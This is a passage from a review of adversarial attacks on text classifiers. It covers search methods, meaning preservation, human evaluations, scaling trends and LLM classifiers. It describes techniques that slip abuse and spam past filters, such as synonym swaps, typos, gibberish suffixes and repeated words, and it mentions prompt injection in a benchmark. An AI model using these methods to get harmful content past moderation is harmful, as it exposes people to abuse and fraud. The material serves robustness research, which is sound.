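Changing the search space raised the success rate far more than changing the search method. With words ranked by deletion, switching from embeddings to HowNet as the source of substitutes raised the success rate by 58 percentage points. Keeping embeddings but switching from deletion ranking to particle swarm search raised it by 13.5 points and took over 100 times as many queries.

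Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, the genetic search used more queries than beam search in 11 and succeeded more often in only one. The particle swarm had the highest success rates on Yelp, but over all the tests it beat beam search by an average of just 1.2% and used 6.3 times as many queries, even after Yoo and colleagues left out one extreme case. On the one-sentence MR reviews with WordNet synonyms, beam search succeeded 65.8% of the time with 303 queries, and the swarm 65.4% with 2,078. Zang and colleagues' finding that their swarm clearly beat a greedy search seems right, but on short texts the much simpler beam search does just as well.

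Random order did surprisingly well. Jin and colleagues had found that TextFooler was much weaker when it picked words at random, but they held the share of changed words fixed. In Yoo and colleagues' test, the attack could continue until it had tried every word, so a bad order mostly led to more edits. On Yelp reviews that every method attacked successfully, with replacements from the embeddings, random order changed 8.2% of the words, ranking by deletion changed 6.9%, and beam search changed 3.2%.

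The best method also depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Yoo and colleagues tested different limits, up to 20,000 queries per Yelp review and 3,000 for shorter texts. On both sets of reviews, the methods that rank words did well under low limits, but plain greedy and beam search overtook them as the limit rose. With very few queries, random order beat ranking by deletion, which uses one query on each word before it changes anything. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for a sentence or two and word ranking for anything much longer.

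A claim that one search method is better than another means little unless both attacks used the same substitutes, constraints and query budget. For this reason, TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing recipes "out of the box". As recently as 2026, Singh and colleagues built GAversary inside TextAttack and compared it with BAE, whose constraints are much stricter than GAversary's.

### TextAttack in 2026

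TextAttack is still maintained. The package page of Morris and colleagues lists version 0.3.11, signed on 14 August 2026, and still labels the software "alpha". The previous version was already out by the spring of 2024, so releases have become rare. The documentation now lists 24 recipes. One newer recipe, "bad-characters", inserts invisible characters or replaces letters with lookalikes, and others attack French, Spanish and Chinese classifiers. The package also has modules for data augmentation and adversarial training.

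The ready-made victim models are older. The package page lists 82 as of October 2020, mostly BERT and its relatives, along with some earlier kinds of network. Users can attack a newer model by writing a short wrapper that takes a list of texts and returns the model's predictions.

Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) designed OpenAttack, the best-known alternative, to complement TextAttack. They argue that TextAttack's four parts don't suit attacks that rewrite a whole sentence, because such attacks don't go through a text one edit at a time. OpenAttack has a looser structure, and three of its first 15 attacks paraphrase or generate sentences. It also supported Chinese and could run several attacks in parallel, but TextAttack has since added both features. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a study of Tibetan, likewise describes TextAttack as more rigorous and OpenAttack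 as more flexible.

The sentence-level attacks produce texts less similar to the originals. In Zeng and colleagues' test on short film reviews, a paraphrasing attack called SCPN fooled BERT 68% of the time without using any information from the model, but the average similarity between its texts and the originals was only 0.56. TextFooler succeeded 90% of the time with a similarity of 0.87.

Researchers often use attacks from both toolkits. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a competition to produce adversarial texts, combined several of them. *DecisionRobust* (October 2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions based on text and images, still includes TextFooler, DeepWordBug and the particle swarm attack. It also adds paraphrases and prompt injection, where an attacker plants text that the model may treat as an instruction.

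### What a recipe can't test

A recipe can differ from the attack it is named after. According to TextAttack's documentation, the BAE recipe only replaces words, so it leaves out the stronger version that also inserts them. BERT-Attack was so slow that its recipe now considers eight candidates per word by default, compared with 48 in the original paper. TextFooler's minimum word similarity is 0.5 in the recipe and 0.7 in Jin and colleagues' paper.

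These differences can affect the results. When Morris and colleagues checked their recipes against published figures, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on the MR reviews was 88.7%, close to the original 86.7%. For the genetic attack on an older kind of network, the success rate on IMDB reviews fell from 97% to 73%, and the share of words it changed fell from 14.7% to 4%. Morris and colleagues had expected a lower success rate because they used a faster version with a stricter language check. They also tested only 100 IMDB reviews, since some attacks would have needed more than four days to get through 1,000.

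Results also differ between the two toolkits. Both teams attacked a BERT model trained on SST-2, a set of short film reviews. DeepWordBug succeeded 81.3% of the time in TextAttack and 46% in OpenAttack. BAE succeeded 66.6% of the time in TextAttack and 77% in OpenAttack, but it changed 14.5% of the words in TextAttack and 68% in OpenAttack, so it is hard to call the two versions the same attack.

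Results can also depend on the version of TextAttack. Its *Releases* page lists fixes for a bug that made the software report too few queries and another that made it try BERT's least likely replacements first. Papers should therefore give the version and settings they used, since their results may otherwise be hard to reproduce.

The bigger problem is that a recipe tests a classifier against only one kind of edit. In Yoo and colleagues' experiment on Yelp reviews, an attack ranked words by deletion and took replacements from the embeddings, and BERT withstood it about two thirds of the time. With replacements from HowNet, the same search fooled BERT 92% of the time. A developer who ran only the first test could easily have thought the classifier was fairly robust. If developers know which recipe a test will use, they can train the classifier against that recipe and leave it vulnerable to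 others.

A successful edit may exist even when an attack fails, because a greedy search tries only a tiny fraction of the possible versions. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack under the same constraints. Running several recipes and counting a text as safe only if every attack on it fails gives a tighter limit. But this helps only if the original labels are still correct for the altered texts, which no recipe can check.

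## Do the altered texts still mean the same?

Attack software uses similarity scores to check that an edit leaves the correct label unchanged, but edits that reverse the meaning sometimes pass this check. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a reviewer called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and a BERT classifier rated the review as negative with 84% confidence. TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and the classifier then rated it as positive with almost 100% confidence. This counted as a success under TextFooler's rules, but the edited review more or less calls the film memorable, so a human reader might well agree with the classifier.

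### How a reversed meaning gets past the filters

"Hardly" and "just" are probably close together in the embeddings because they mean nearly the same thing in sentences such as "it had hardly begun" and "it had just begun". The sentence check is meant to catch the mistake, but the similarity score stays high because every other word in the review is unchanged.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) found the sentence similarity check to be weak. They took news texts that TextFooler had altered and put other kinds of words in the same positions. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. With random common words in up to ten positions, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, and many attacks set their threshold at around 0.85 or lower. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020), Morris had already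 exploited this weakness to attack the sentence encoder itself, swapping in antonyms while keeping the similarity score as high as possible.

Comparing individual words works better, but only against some mistakes. Chiang and Lee scored the counter-fitted embeddings on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect test gets 1. The embeddings scored 0.98 at telling synonyms from antonyms, but only 0.63 at telling synonyms that fit the context from synonyms for another sense of the word. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but it doesn't fit in "I highly recommend it".

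Chiang and Lee also looked at 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news texts. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the sense used in the text, while 75.4% were synonyms for some other sense. A program identified the senses, and such programs make mistakes, so these figures are rough. But the gap is so large that most of the replacements were probably wrong.

### Resetting the thresholds to match human judgement

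Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers original texts side by side with versions altered by TextFooler or by the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people judged each pair, with 100 pairs for each combination of attack and dataset. Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack.

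Alzantot and colleagues reported that people found their altered texts similar to the originals. The wording of the question may explain the difference. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "can't compares".

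They then looked for thresholds that would satisfy human judges. First they asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, and from the answers they set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. (TextFooler's recipe uses 0.5.) Next they generated texts at five sentence similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 examples from each. At 0.98, the judges agreed on average that the meaning survived. Morris and colleagues added LanguageTool to reject new grammatical errors, and called the resulting attack TFAdjusted. It searches in the same way as TextFooler, but it almost always fails:

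| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold lowered TFAdjusted's success rate the most. Removing it raised the rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7% and removing the grammar check raised it to 11.6%. A more thorough search hardly increased the success rate. Under the same strict rules, genetic search succeeded 12.0% of the time on MR and used about 4,400 queries per text, compared with 27 for the greedy search.

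The other attacks were not necessarily all invalid, because a strict threshold also rejects good synonyms. Chiang and Lee found that other forms of the same word tend to score higher than true synonyms, so raising the threshold favours swaps such as "film" for "films". They also found that LanguageTool misses many of the resulting errors. When they put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, it reported an average of only 0.97 errors. TFAdjusted's texts may therefore contain grammatical errors even though LanguageTool found none.

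Some of the surviving attacks are still convincing. TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's classification changed from negative to positive, although the review is still clearly negative.

### Does the label survive?

Morris and colleagues asked whether the altered texts kept their meaning. This is a stricter test than an attack on a sentiment classifier has to pass, because a review can lose some of its meaning and still be clearly favourable or unfavourable. Two later studies asked people to label the altered texts.

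In the first study, *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had people as well as algorithms write the attacks. They recruited 43 crowd workers to alter 170 IMDB film reviews to fool a RoBERTa classifier, which was 93.8% accurate on unaltered reviews. Participants could replace single words but not add or delete any. They saw how much the classifier relied on each word and its new prediction after every change, and had to make at least 15 attempts per review.

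In a practice round, where participants could ignore meaning and grammar, they fooled the classifier 86% of the time. When they had to preserve both, their success rate fell to 48.8%. TextFooler succeeded on 99.4% of the same reviews and the particle swarm attack on 100%, while BAE succeeded on 43.0% and the genetic attack on 38.2%.

A separate group of 120 people rated the sentiment of the texts, and another 120 rated how natural they were. Only 58% of the successful human attacks kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler, 86% for the genetic attack and 82% for both BAE and the swarm. People therefore produced a valid adversarial example for about 28% of the reviews (0.488 × 0.58). Among the successful attacks that kept the sentiment, the human and machine-made texts did not differ significantly in naturalness. People needed about 11 queries per successful attack, while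 TextFooler needed 515, but the human count leaves out the queries used to show them which words mattered.

A substitution can reverse the meaning of a sentence without changing how people rate the whole review. In one of the reviews, the reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" they had ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and RoBERTa's prediction switched to positive. People who read the whole altered review still gave it 1.0 out of 5, the most negative rating possible. A long review usually expresses its opinion several times, so one wrong word rarely changes how readers interpret it.

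Short texts give readers less context for working out the original meaning when words are changed. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, used texts of at most 50 words from film and business reviews. They ran nine attacks from TextAttack and surveyed 378 people, 200 of them through a paid crowdsourcing site and the rest through channels such as LinkedIn and university networks. Each participant first saw five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals. For each text, they chose a positive or negative label, judged the grammar and clarity, and said whether a computer had altered it.

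Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that 28.14% of the attacks changed how people understood the text. That overstates the damage, because participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals. The edits seem to account for a difference of about 17 percentage points, and this varied greatly between attacks:

| Attack | Correctly labelled by people | Suspected of being altered |
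|---|---|---|
| Unaltered originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Genetic (faster version) | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

People labelled BAE's altered texts correctly only slightly more often than chance. BAE has one of the strictest sentence similarity thresholds of any attack recipe, so a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that an altered text keeps its original label.

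TextFooler's altered texts were not significantly harder to label than the originals. Even if every mislabelled text were an invalid attack, its success rate on MR would fall only from 86.6% to about 74%, far above TFAdjusted's 10.6%. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different classifiers and samples, but it suggests that most of TextFooler's attacks on sentiment classifiers cause real errors, even though many of the texts read badly.

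Readers often notice the changes. Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered texts, and in those they suspected, they picked out 45.28% of the changed words. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear" but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". Morris and colleagues got similar results for TextFooler on MR, where judges flagged 57% of the altered reviews and 19% of the originals.

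These numbers probably overstate how much an ordinary reader would notice, since both groups of participants knew that a computer had altered some of the texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose examples to cover small and large edits evenly, up to 40% of the words, so heavily edited texts may be more common in their sample than in real attacks.

### Do the edits have to go unnoticed?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that for many attackers it doesn't matter whether readers notice the changes. Someone posting abuse wants to get past the filter, and a visible typo or a strange ending is acceptable if the target still understands the insult. The researchers therefore rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful message and using few queries above keeping edits small and the writing fluent.

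The ROCKET attack uses tricks that need no expertise. It inserts spaces or stray characters, deletes, swaps or replaces letters, and adds distracting words. For example, to get abuse past a filter, it adds the word "peace" 180 times. Any reader would notice the repetition, but the insult is still there.

Chen and colleagues had three annotators judge 100 pairs of texts per attack for each of two tasks, detecting fake product reviews and detecting abuse. A score of 2 means the harmful message survived completely, and 0 means none of it did. The attacks had access only to the classifier's decisions.

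| Attack | Success rate on abusive tweets | Message preserved, fake reviews | Message preserved, abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 1.78 | 1.98 |
| DeepWordBug (lighter edits) | 56.4% | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| Particle swarm | 66.9% | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 0.45 | 0.35 |

In abusive texts, the crude edits preserved the message better than the supposed synonyms did. This makes sense because an insult remains insulting when misspelt, while a swear word often has no synonym that hurts as much.

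The argument is weaker for spam. Chen and colleagues didn't have anyone rate altered spam, and the attacks they tested almost never fooled the spam classifiers. The most successful attack was BERT-Attack on one set of emails, at 2.2%, and ROCKET on another, at 6.5%. Chen and colleagues also concede that spam and fake news get a better response when they look natural. Dyrmishi and colleagues similarly note that a phishing email in awkward English may get past the filter but then fail to fool the people who read it.

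So the two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Both say the right test depends on what the attacker wants. A fraudster has to be believed as well as understood, while an abuser only has to be understood. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła et al.) covers both cases by defining adversarial examples as variants of a malicious text that "fulfil the original goal but evade detection".

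Newer work still often aims for edits that look natural. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to write attacks meant to read naturally and stay close to the original meaning. *Q-FAKER* (2025) takes its test data, including spam, from Chen and colleagues, but measures quality with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a fluency score and a count of grammatical errors. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, call adversarial edits "often human-imperceptible", although their detector works by finding words that look out of place. By contrast, *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of language models that review research papers, recruited 31 master's and PhD students, partly to test whether readers notice edits to a paper.

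*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives the usual reason for relying on automatic scores, which is that human checks are slow and expensive. That is true during the search, when an attack may try thousands of versions, but it doesn't justify leaving the finished texts unchecked. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per rating, so ten ratings for each of 100 pairs cost $60.

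### What "the same meaning" requires in three tasks

In a sentiment test, an altered text only has to keep its overall sentiment, so a clumsy synonym is harmless. Changing "good" to "adequate" may be fine if the only labels are positive and negative, but not if the classifier predicts a star rating. The best check is to have several people label the altered texts without seeing the originals, then compare their error rate with that of people labelling unaltered texts.

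An altered spam message must still be spam, and it must still be able to bring the spammer responses. Suppose a message reads "Call this number today to claim your free prize". "Ring this number now to collect your free gift" meets both requirements, and so does a version with a few typos. If an attack changes a digit of the phone number, the message is still spam and the filter is still wrong to let it through, but the spammer gets no calls. Chen and colleagues' definition doesn't separate these cases, because it only requires the message to remain "illegal or time-wasting", and an advert with a wrong number still wastes time. Such a message could reasonably count as a successful attack in a test of a spam filter, but it should not count in an estimate of what spammers can gain.

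Loan descriptions are harder, because the correct label is whether the borrower will repay, which a reader can't tell from the text. Rewording an application doesn't change the borrower's finances, so a label-based test would accept almost any edit, including a lie. A sensible rule is that the new text must make the same factual claims about the loan's purpose and the applicant's job, income and debts. "I want to combine my card debts into one loan" can replace "I want to consolidate my credit cards". But changing "six years as a nurse" to "sixteen years as a nurse" makes the statement false, and falls under the rules for altered figures in financial data. A sentence encoder would probably miss this change, since the two versions differ by a single word.

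## Why do small changes flip a classifier, and are larger models harder to fool?

If readers give an altered review the same label as the original and the classifier doesn't, the problem lies in what the classifier learned. Researchers have suggested that classifiers rely too heavily on a few telltale words, learn too little about rare words, and have decision boundaries that lie close to ordinary texts. These explanations are compatible, but none accounts for all the evidence.

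### Reliance on cue words

A classifier learns to use whatever separates the classes in its training data. If "free" and "prize" appear mostly in spam, a filter can classify most messages correctly by giving those words large weights. An attacker then needs to change only a few words, as in the toy film review model, where replacing "great" was enough.

*SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a study of spam in text messages, found signs of this in large language models. Llama 2 70B often flagged legitimate messages that contained words such as "offer", "win", "prize" and "free". It tended to miss spam without them, including a fake bank message about a password reset. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers read the errors but didn't remove the words to see whether the classification changed.

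A word's position also matters, so cue words can't be the whole explanation. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested an attack that inserts a "magic word" into spam to get it past GPT-2 and BERT classifiers. On the LingSpam email dataset, the attack succeeded every time when the word came first, 31% to 47% of the time when it came one place later, and only 4% to 10% of the time when it came at the end. A filter that only added up word weights would give the email the same score wherever the word appeared.

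Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, give an example that fits even less well. They asked Llama 3 8B to classify a review that called a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women", then replaced one word at a time:

| Swap | Negative score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| "refreshingly" to "blithely" | 0.33 |
| "look" to "heed" | 0.78 |
| "fanciful" to "awesome" | 0.94 |
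| "humor" to "fun" | 0.97 |
| "serious" to "deeply" | 0.97 |

The first swap removes a word of praise, so it makes sense that the negative score rose. But the biggest increase came from replacing "look", which expresses no opinion, and adding "awesome" raised the negative score further.

### Rare words

"Blithely" and "heed" are also much rarer than the words they replaced. A model that has seen a word only a few times in training may respond to it erratically, because it has had little chance to learn how the word affects the label.

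*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) compares how often replaced words and their replacements appeared in the classifier's training set. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDB reviews, a typical replaced word appeared about 1,000 times and a typical replacement about 80 times. In a shorter review of a romantic comedy, PWWS replaced "smart sweet" with "impertinent odoriferous", and RoBERTa's prediction changed from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative.

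Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, extended the idea from single words to n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. They defined the n-gram frequency of a text x with L words as

Φₙ(x) = [φ(g₁) + φ(g₂) + … + φ(g_(L−n+1))] / (L − n + 1),

where g₁, g₂ and so on are the n-grams in the text and φ(g) is the number of times g appears in the training set. They then ran six attacks against three kinds of network. The altered text had a lower frequency than the original in 91.3% of cases for single words and 93.5% for pairs.

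Counting pairs of adjacent words catches some attacks that counting single words misses. One attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning" in a review that doubted whether children would "be impressed by" a film. "Stunning" appeared 22 times in the training set and "impressed" 6 times, but the pairs "be stunning" and "stunning by" never appeared.

Rare n-grams can make a classifier perform worse even without an attacker. When Lu and colleagues made random swaps in IMDB reviews, a convolutional network did worse on versions with rarer n-grams than on those with more common ones. They also found that training on texts with rare n-grams improved robustness about as much as training on texts altered using gradients.

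However, most synonyms are rarer than the word a writer first chose, so an attacker will usually end up with rarer words by chance. Mozes and colleagues tested this by replacing random words with random synonyms. The typical frequency fell from about 2,000 to about 30, a steeper drop than under PWWS, yet RoBERTa still classified 87.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 41.0% under PWWS. Rarity alone can't explain why attacks succeed. Common words can also work, as when changing "film" to "films" fooled BERT.

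Mozes and colleagues also restricted the attacks to replacements as common as the original words. This made the attacks much weaker, but it also left fewer candidate words, so it is hard to tell whether the attacks weakened because the replacements were more common or because there were fewer to choose from.

### Boundaries close to ordinary texts

PWWS did more damage than random synonyms because it searched for substitutions that moved a text towards the classifier's decision boundary. This boundary separates the texts the classifier assigns to different classes. If it lies close to most ordinary texts, random edits will rarely cross it, but an attacker who can tell which edits lead towards it will often succeed.

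An invented example shows how much more chosen word swaps can change a classifier's output than random ones. Suppose a linear classifier gives a review a total, z, of 3, which the sigmoid function converts to 95% positive. The attacker makes 25 swaps, each of which moves z up or down by 0.2. If the swaps are random, most of their effects cancel out. The typical net change is 0.2 × √25 = 1, which leaves the review between 88% and 98% positive. If the attacker tests each swap first and uses only those that lower z, the changes add up to 25 × 0.2 = 5. This lowers z to −2, which makes the review 12% positive.

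Another of Mozes and colleagues' tests supports this account. They again chose words at random, but picked the synonym that lowered RoBERTa's confidence the most. Accuracy on IMDB fell to 41.5%, almost the same as under PWWS, which also ranks words by importance. On long reviews, choosing the right replacement seems to matter more than finding the most important word. Ranking helped the attack more on short reviews, where accuracy was 68.9% without it and 57.4% with it.

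There is also some evidence that certain texts lie closer to the boundary than others. In *From Insight to Exploit*, different attacks on the same language model succeeded on many of the same texts. But a text with a high score can still be close to the boundary, since two swaps flipped the romantic comedy that RoBERTa had rated 99.9% positive.

This explanation leaves out why the boundary is so close and which swap will cross it. Cue words and rare words partly explain both, but nobody would have predicted from them that "heed" would do so much damage.

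Average accuracy, robustness to random edits and robustness to an attacker who searches for edits that fool the model are therefore separate measures. For RoBERTa on IMDB, they were 93.4%, 87.3% and 41.0%. People often cite one of the first two as evidence that a model is hard to attack.

### What model size changes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested two families of open models at many sizes. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Qwen2.5 was trained on about 60 times as much text as Pythia.

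The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models for six classification tasks. The first four were detecting spam emails, judging IMDB reviews, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, and choosing the more harmless of two conversations. The other two were simple puzzles in which the model checked whether two passwords matched or which of two words was longer. The researchers used Qwen2.5 for the first four tasks.

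All three attacks add a string of tokens to the end of the text, usually gibberish, and leave the original words alone:

- RandomToken adds ten random tokens and keeps trying new sets, up to 1,280 times in the main tests.
- GCG is a white-box attack that uses gradients to improve ten tokens over several rounds.
- BEAST builds up a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven best versions at each step.

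One email that GCG altered, an automatic report of a failed download, ends with "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". A person would still recognise it as legitimate mail. The results may not carry over to synonym swaps, which have to stay close to the original meaning. Howe and colleagues cite one earlier study that found larger models somewhat harder to fool with a substitution attack.

Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On IMDB reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it did better against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference in the word length puzzle. With Qwen2.5, larger size seemed to help on reviews and harmlessness but not on spam. Average accuracy would not have shown these differences,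 because even the smallest Pythia model classified 98.0% of unaltered emails correctly, compared with 99.0% for the largest.

More computing power helped the attacker much more predictably. Let ρ be the attack success rate and κ the amount of computation the attacker uses. Howe and colleagues fitted their results with

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log κ + b,

where a and b are constants for a given model, task and attack. This means that the odds of success, ρ/(1 − ρ), grow in proportion to κᵃ. If a were 0.5, for example, using four times as much computation would double the odds, which would raise a success rate of 10% to about 18%. Larger Pythia models took more steps to fool, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Each step costs more on a larger model, so larger models in both families were more expensive to attack.

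Model size mattered more once the researchers added adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but each round required so much more computation that they used more overall.

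Larger models also stayed more robust when the attack changed slightly. After training on emails with gibberish at the end, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness when the gibberish came 90% of the way through, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted gibberish at the start of the email.

Howe and colleagues then compared how much computation attackers and defenders needed. When a defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more computation to maintain a 2% success rate on spam, but less than twice as much. This was true at every model size they tested. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might gain the advantage with very large models, but that is an extrapolation from models that are small by the standards of 2026.

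### Language models under random edits

Instead of training a classifier, many developers now give a language model a list of labels and ask it to choose one. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open models with 9 billion parameters or fewer this way. One task was to sort 500 requests to a voice assistant into 60 types, such as setting an alarm. They then randomly changed the requests and looked at the 28 models that had done reasonably well on the originals.

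Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points, and removing punctuation made almost no difference. Putting everything in lower case had no effect on any model, probably because the requests were already in lower case. Typos did the most damage, and their effects varied widely:

| Model | Accuracy lost to typos (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.3 |
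| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25.9 |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on the original requests, at 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy about nine times as much as they lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's. The exact figures are uncertain because Ganesh and colleagues generated only one random set of typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models on realistic typing mistakes and likewise found that larger models weren't always more robust. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't help.

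Results on spam look better at first. *SpaLLM-Guard* applied fixed edits to spam text messages, such as extra spaces, swapped characters and substituted words. GPT-4 caught 98.7% of the originals and 98.7% to 99.7% of the altered versions, depending on the edit. DeepSeek-V2 caught 89.3% of the originals but only 81.6% under the worst edit. Mixtral 8×7B, after fine-tuning on spam, caught at least 97.4% under every edit and caught all the messages with substituted words.

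These figures are less impressive than they seem because the robustness test used only spam, so a model that called everything spam would score 100%. Llama 2 70B caught at least 94.9% of the altered messages, but in a separate test without examples in the prompt, it flagged about 53% of legitimate messages. In that separate test, GPT-4 rarely flagged legitimate messages but caught only 85.7% of spam, so the spam in the robustness test was probably easier to detect.

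Much smaller models can also withstand visible edits. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a BERT spam detector's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.1% when an attack added spaces to the messages. Random forests and other older methods fell below 20%, so the kind of model clearly matters. The details of the test also matter. *SpaLLM-Guard* cites an earlier study in which similar edits lowered the accuracy of every model, including those based on BERT, by more than 40%.

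### Language models against an attacker who searches

Most of the classic attacks rely on a score, which a language model that answers in words may not provide. Formento and colleagues derive one by prompting the model for up to 20 guesses at the label, then for its confidence in each, from "lowest" to "highest". They convert these ratings to points and use each class's share of the points as its score. The attacker picks up to five words at random, tries synonyms from the counter-fitted embeddings, and keeps a swap if it lowers the score of the correct class.

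They compared this with an attack in which the model rewrites the text with synonyms but doesn't search for the best ones:

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy under search | Success rate without search | Success rate with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, short film reviews | 90.6% | 72.7% | 2.2% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, AG's News | 61.6% | 43.1% | 0.3% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, yes-or-no questions | 60.2% | 32.7% | 1.7% | 45.7% |
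| Mistral 7B, short film reviews | 87.9% | 71.8% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B, yes-or-no questions | 59.9% | 36.2% | 1.2% | 39.3% |

Searching raised the success rate at least fivefold in every row. Successful attacks on film reviews took only about 25 queries on average.

A success rate of 20% is far below TextFooler's rate against BERT, but it doesn't show that Llama 3 8B is much harder to fool, because TextFooler isn't limited to five randomly chosen words. When Formento and colleagues allowed more swaps and more synonyms per word, their success rate rose. *SEP-Attack*, which allowed ten attempts per text, fooled the same two model families on well over half of Yelp reviews. On news topics, Llama 3 8B was also much less accurate than BERT before any attack, because BERT had been trained on thousands of labelled articles.

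Larger models show a similar gap between attacks with and without feedback. *From Insight to Exploit* tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. PromptAttack, which uses typos, synonyms and paraphrases without adapting them to the model's answers, succeeded at most 1.2% of the time. In another attack, language models rewrote each text for up to eight rounds, using the classifier's answers as feedback. This fooled GPT-4o on 51.5% of spam text messages and 96.8% of hateful messages. The rewrites could change far more than a few words, so these figures don't measure robustness to synonym swaps. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 may do better.

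How robust a model appears also depends on how many altered versions of a text the attack tests. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked models that rank search results or score chatbot answers. They tested up to 256 versions of a text at each step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 in total. When they tested fewer, the same models seemed misleadingly robust. Formento and colleagues' attack tested only a tiny fraction as many, so an attacker who tested more could probably fool Llama 3 8B more often than their results suggest.

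## Does training on altered text make a classifier more robust?

If a classifier rates "The service was splendid and swift" as negative, one remedy is to add that sentence to the training data with the label "positive". Training on altered texts makes classifiers harder to fool, but it works best against attacks that resemble the ones used in training. Some attacks have still succeeded in every experiment so far.

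Developers can produce the altered texts in two ways. In data augmentation, they add altered copies of training texts without checking how the model responds to them. In adversarial training, they attack the model and train it on the texts that fool it. In the worked example above, augmentation might have produced "marvellous and quick", which the classifier already rated 93% positive, so the classifier would have learned little from it. Adversarial training would have used "splendid and swift", which the classifier got wrong.

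### The objective and its cost

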